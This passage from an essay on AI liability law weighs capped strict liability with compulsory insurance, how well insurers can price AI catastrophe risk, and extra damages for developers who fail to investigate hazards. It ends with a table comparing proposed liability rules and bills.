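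Suppose a developer worth $400 million has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion catastrophe, an expected harm of $100 million a year. Under strict liability without insurance, it expects to lose only $4 million a year. If it must buy $2 billion of insurance and its liability stops there, a fair annual premium is $20 million. The developer would have a better incentive to avoid the catastrophe, and the victims would receive $2 billion instead of $400 million. But the victims would still bear $8 billion of the loss, and the developer would pay only a fifth of the expected harm.

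An actual premium could be much higher than a fair one. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects premiums of 6–10% of the cover, even for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, more than the entire expected harm in the example. A mutual could return any surplus to its members, but a developer outside one might abandon a useful system just because nobody could price the risk.

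Insurers can also influence how developers behave. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects the nuclear plants it covers and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. A specialised AI insurer could refuse to cover a developer that lacked certain protections. Trout thinks strict liability suits such an insurer better than negligence does. Under negligence, an insurer that covers the whole industry can save money by keeping the accepted standard of care low, because its customers are then less likely to be at fault. Under strict liability, it saves money only if there are fewer or smaller accidents.

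The main doubt is whether insurers can understand the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* notes that insurers lack a stable record of losses and that a single catastrophe might cost more than any one insurer's capital. LawAI argues that insurers are unlikely to model many serious AI risks accurately or get developers to reduce them. Trout replies that a government agency would face the same difficulty, and that an insurer can demand specific precautions even if it can't calculate the risk exactly.

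Trout's own case studies suggest that insurers may struggle to price first failures. Insurers have priced some rare dangers, including nuclear accidents, reasonably well once they knew what to look for. They did much worse with dangers they hadn't considered, such as terrorism on the scale of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. Trout proposes that AI insurers search systematically for new threats, which might make some undiscoverable hazards discoverable. For the rest, the insurance would compensate victims but give the developer no useful guidance about safety.

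Whether it compensates them depends on how the statute defines a catastrophe. If the law lists particular dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, a new kind of disaster might fall outside the list, and the developer would again get one free failure. A definition based on the size of the harm avoids this problem. Under either definition, the three test cases would qualify only if the accident was, or easily could have been, far more destructive, so most first victims would still need another rule.

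Ramakrishnan warns that after a disaster, a developer facing a ruinous judgment might take further risks while the case was pending, hoping to earn enough to survive. Compulsory insurance may reduce this danger, because a developer whose insurance covered the claim would have less reason to take those risks.

### Extra damages for failing to investigate

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer pay more than the victim's loss if it had failed to investigate. One version would punish a developer for not taking reasonable steps to discover and disclose the accident, which would mainly help later victims. Another would punish it for not hiring competent, independent outsiders to look for that kind of danger, which could help before anyone was hurt. After a catastrophe, directors and senior managers might have to pay personally.

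The extra amount need not be large. In the example of the $2 million test, skipping it saved the developer only $400,000 on average when q was 0.36. Testing would be cheaper than skipping it if the court added more than about $11 million to the $100 million award when nobody had looked for the hazard.

Extra damages could also correct a weakness of strict liability. In the version with the imperfect fix, where the developer's own research would have helped victims prove causation, the developer saved $2 million on average by skipping the test. An additional award of more than $40 million against a developer that hadn't tested would make testing the less expensive choice on average, even if half the victims still failed to prove their case.

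Ramakrishnan also proposes extra damages against a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used, if the precaution would plausibly have prevented it. The deep dye in *Roe* was a similar precaution, which other hospitals used but Dr Graham had never heard of. Even if the proposal covered smaller accidents, it wouldn't have applied to him, because all of Ramakrishnan's extra damages require a tort and the court found no negligence. Under a negligence rule, these damages would make developers pay more for harm from discoverable hazards but still nothing for harm from undiscoverable ones.

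Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes could fully overcome the incentive to avoid incriminating research, and he wants regulators or independent experts to have the legal power to check developers' safety work before anyone gets hurt. In a 2024 newspaper article, he thought such regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities were emerging while understanding of AI safety remained immature.

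The table assumes that victims can prove causation and that the harm is of a kind the rule covers.

| Rule | Known danger | Discoverable hazard | Undiscoverable hazard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction rule | Developer pays if the jury infers carelessness | Developer pays if the jury infers carelessness | Usually a free failure | A new kind of failure may not look like a malfunction |
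| Reversed burden of proof | Developer pays unless it proves it took care | Developer pays unless it proves it took care | Free failure only if the developer can prove its case | Careful developers may pay for lack of evidence |
| Ball's certification, for user misuse | User pays, if able | User pays, if able | User pays, if able | Developers can blame users for a model's conduct |
| RISE Act | Victim bears the loss unless the professional was careless or the developer reckless | Same | Usually the same | The 30 days begin only when the developer discovers the problem |
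| Illinois SB 3444 | Victims bear the loss unless the developer was reckless | Victims bear the loss | Victims bear the loss | More protection for larger disasters |
| AB 316 | Developer pays if careless | Developer pays if careless | Free failure | Leaves the foreseeability argument intact |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer pays if the product was defective or the developer careless | Same | Uncertain | Courts may add a knowledge requirement |
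| SB 53 and RAISE Act reporting | Developer pays if careless | Developer pays if careless, with more evidence of notice | Free failure, but later victims may have a claim | Reports may be secret or vague |
| Capped strict liability with insurance | Insurer pays up to the cap | Insurer pays up to the cap | Insurer pays up to the cap, if the definition is broad enough | Excludes most accidents and any loss above the cap |
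| Negligence with extra damages | Careless developer pays, and pays more if it failed to investigate | Same | Free failure | Nothing to add to if the developer wasn't negligent |
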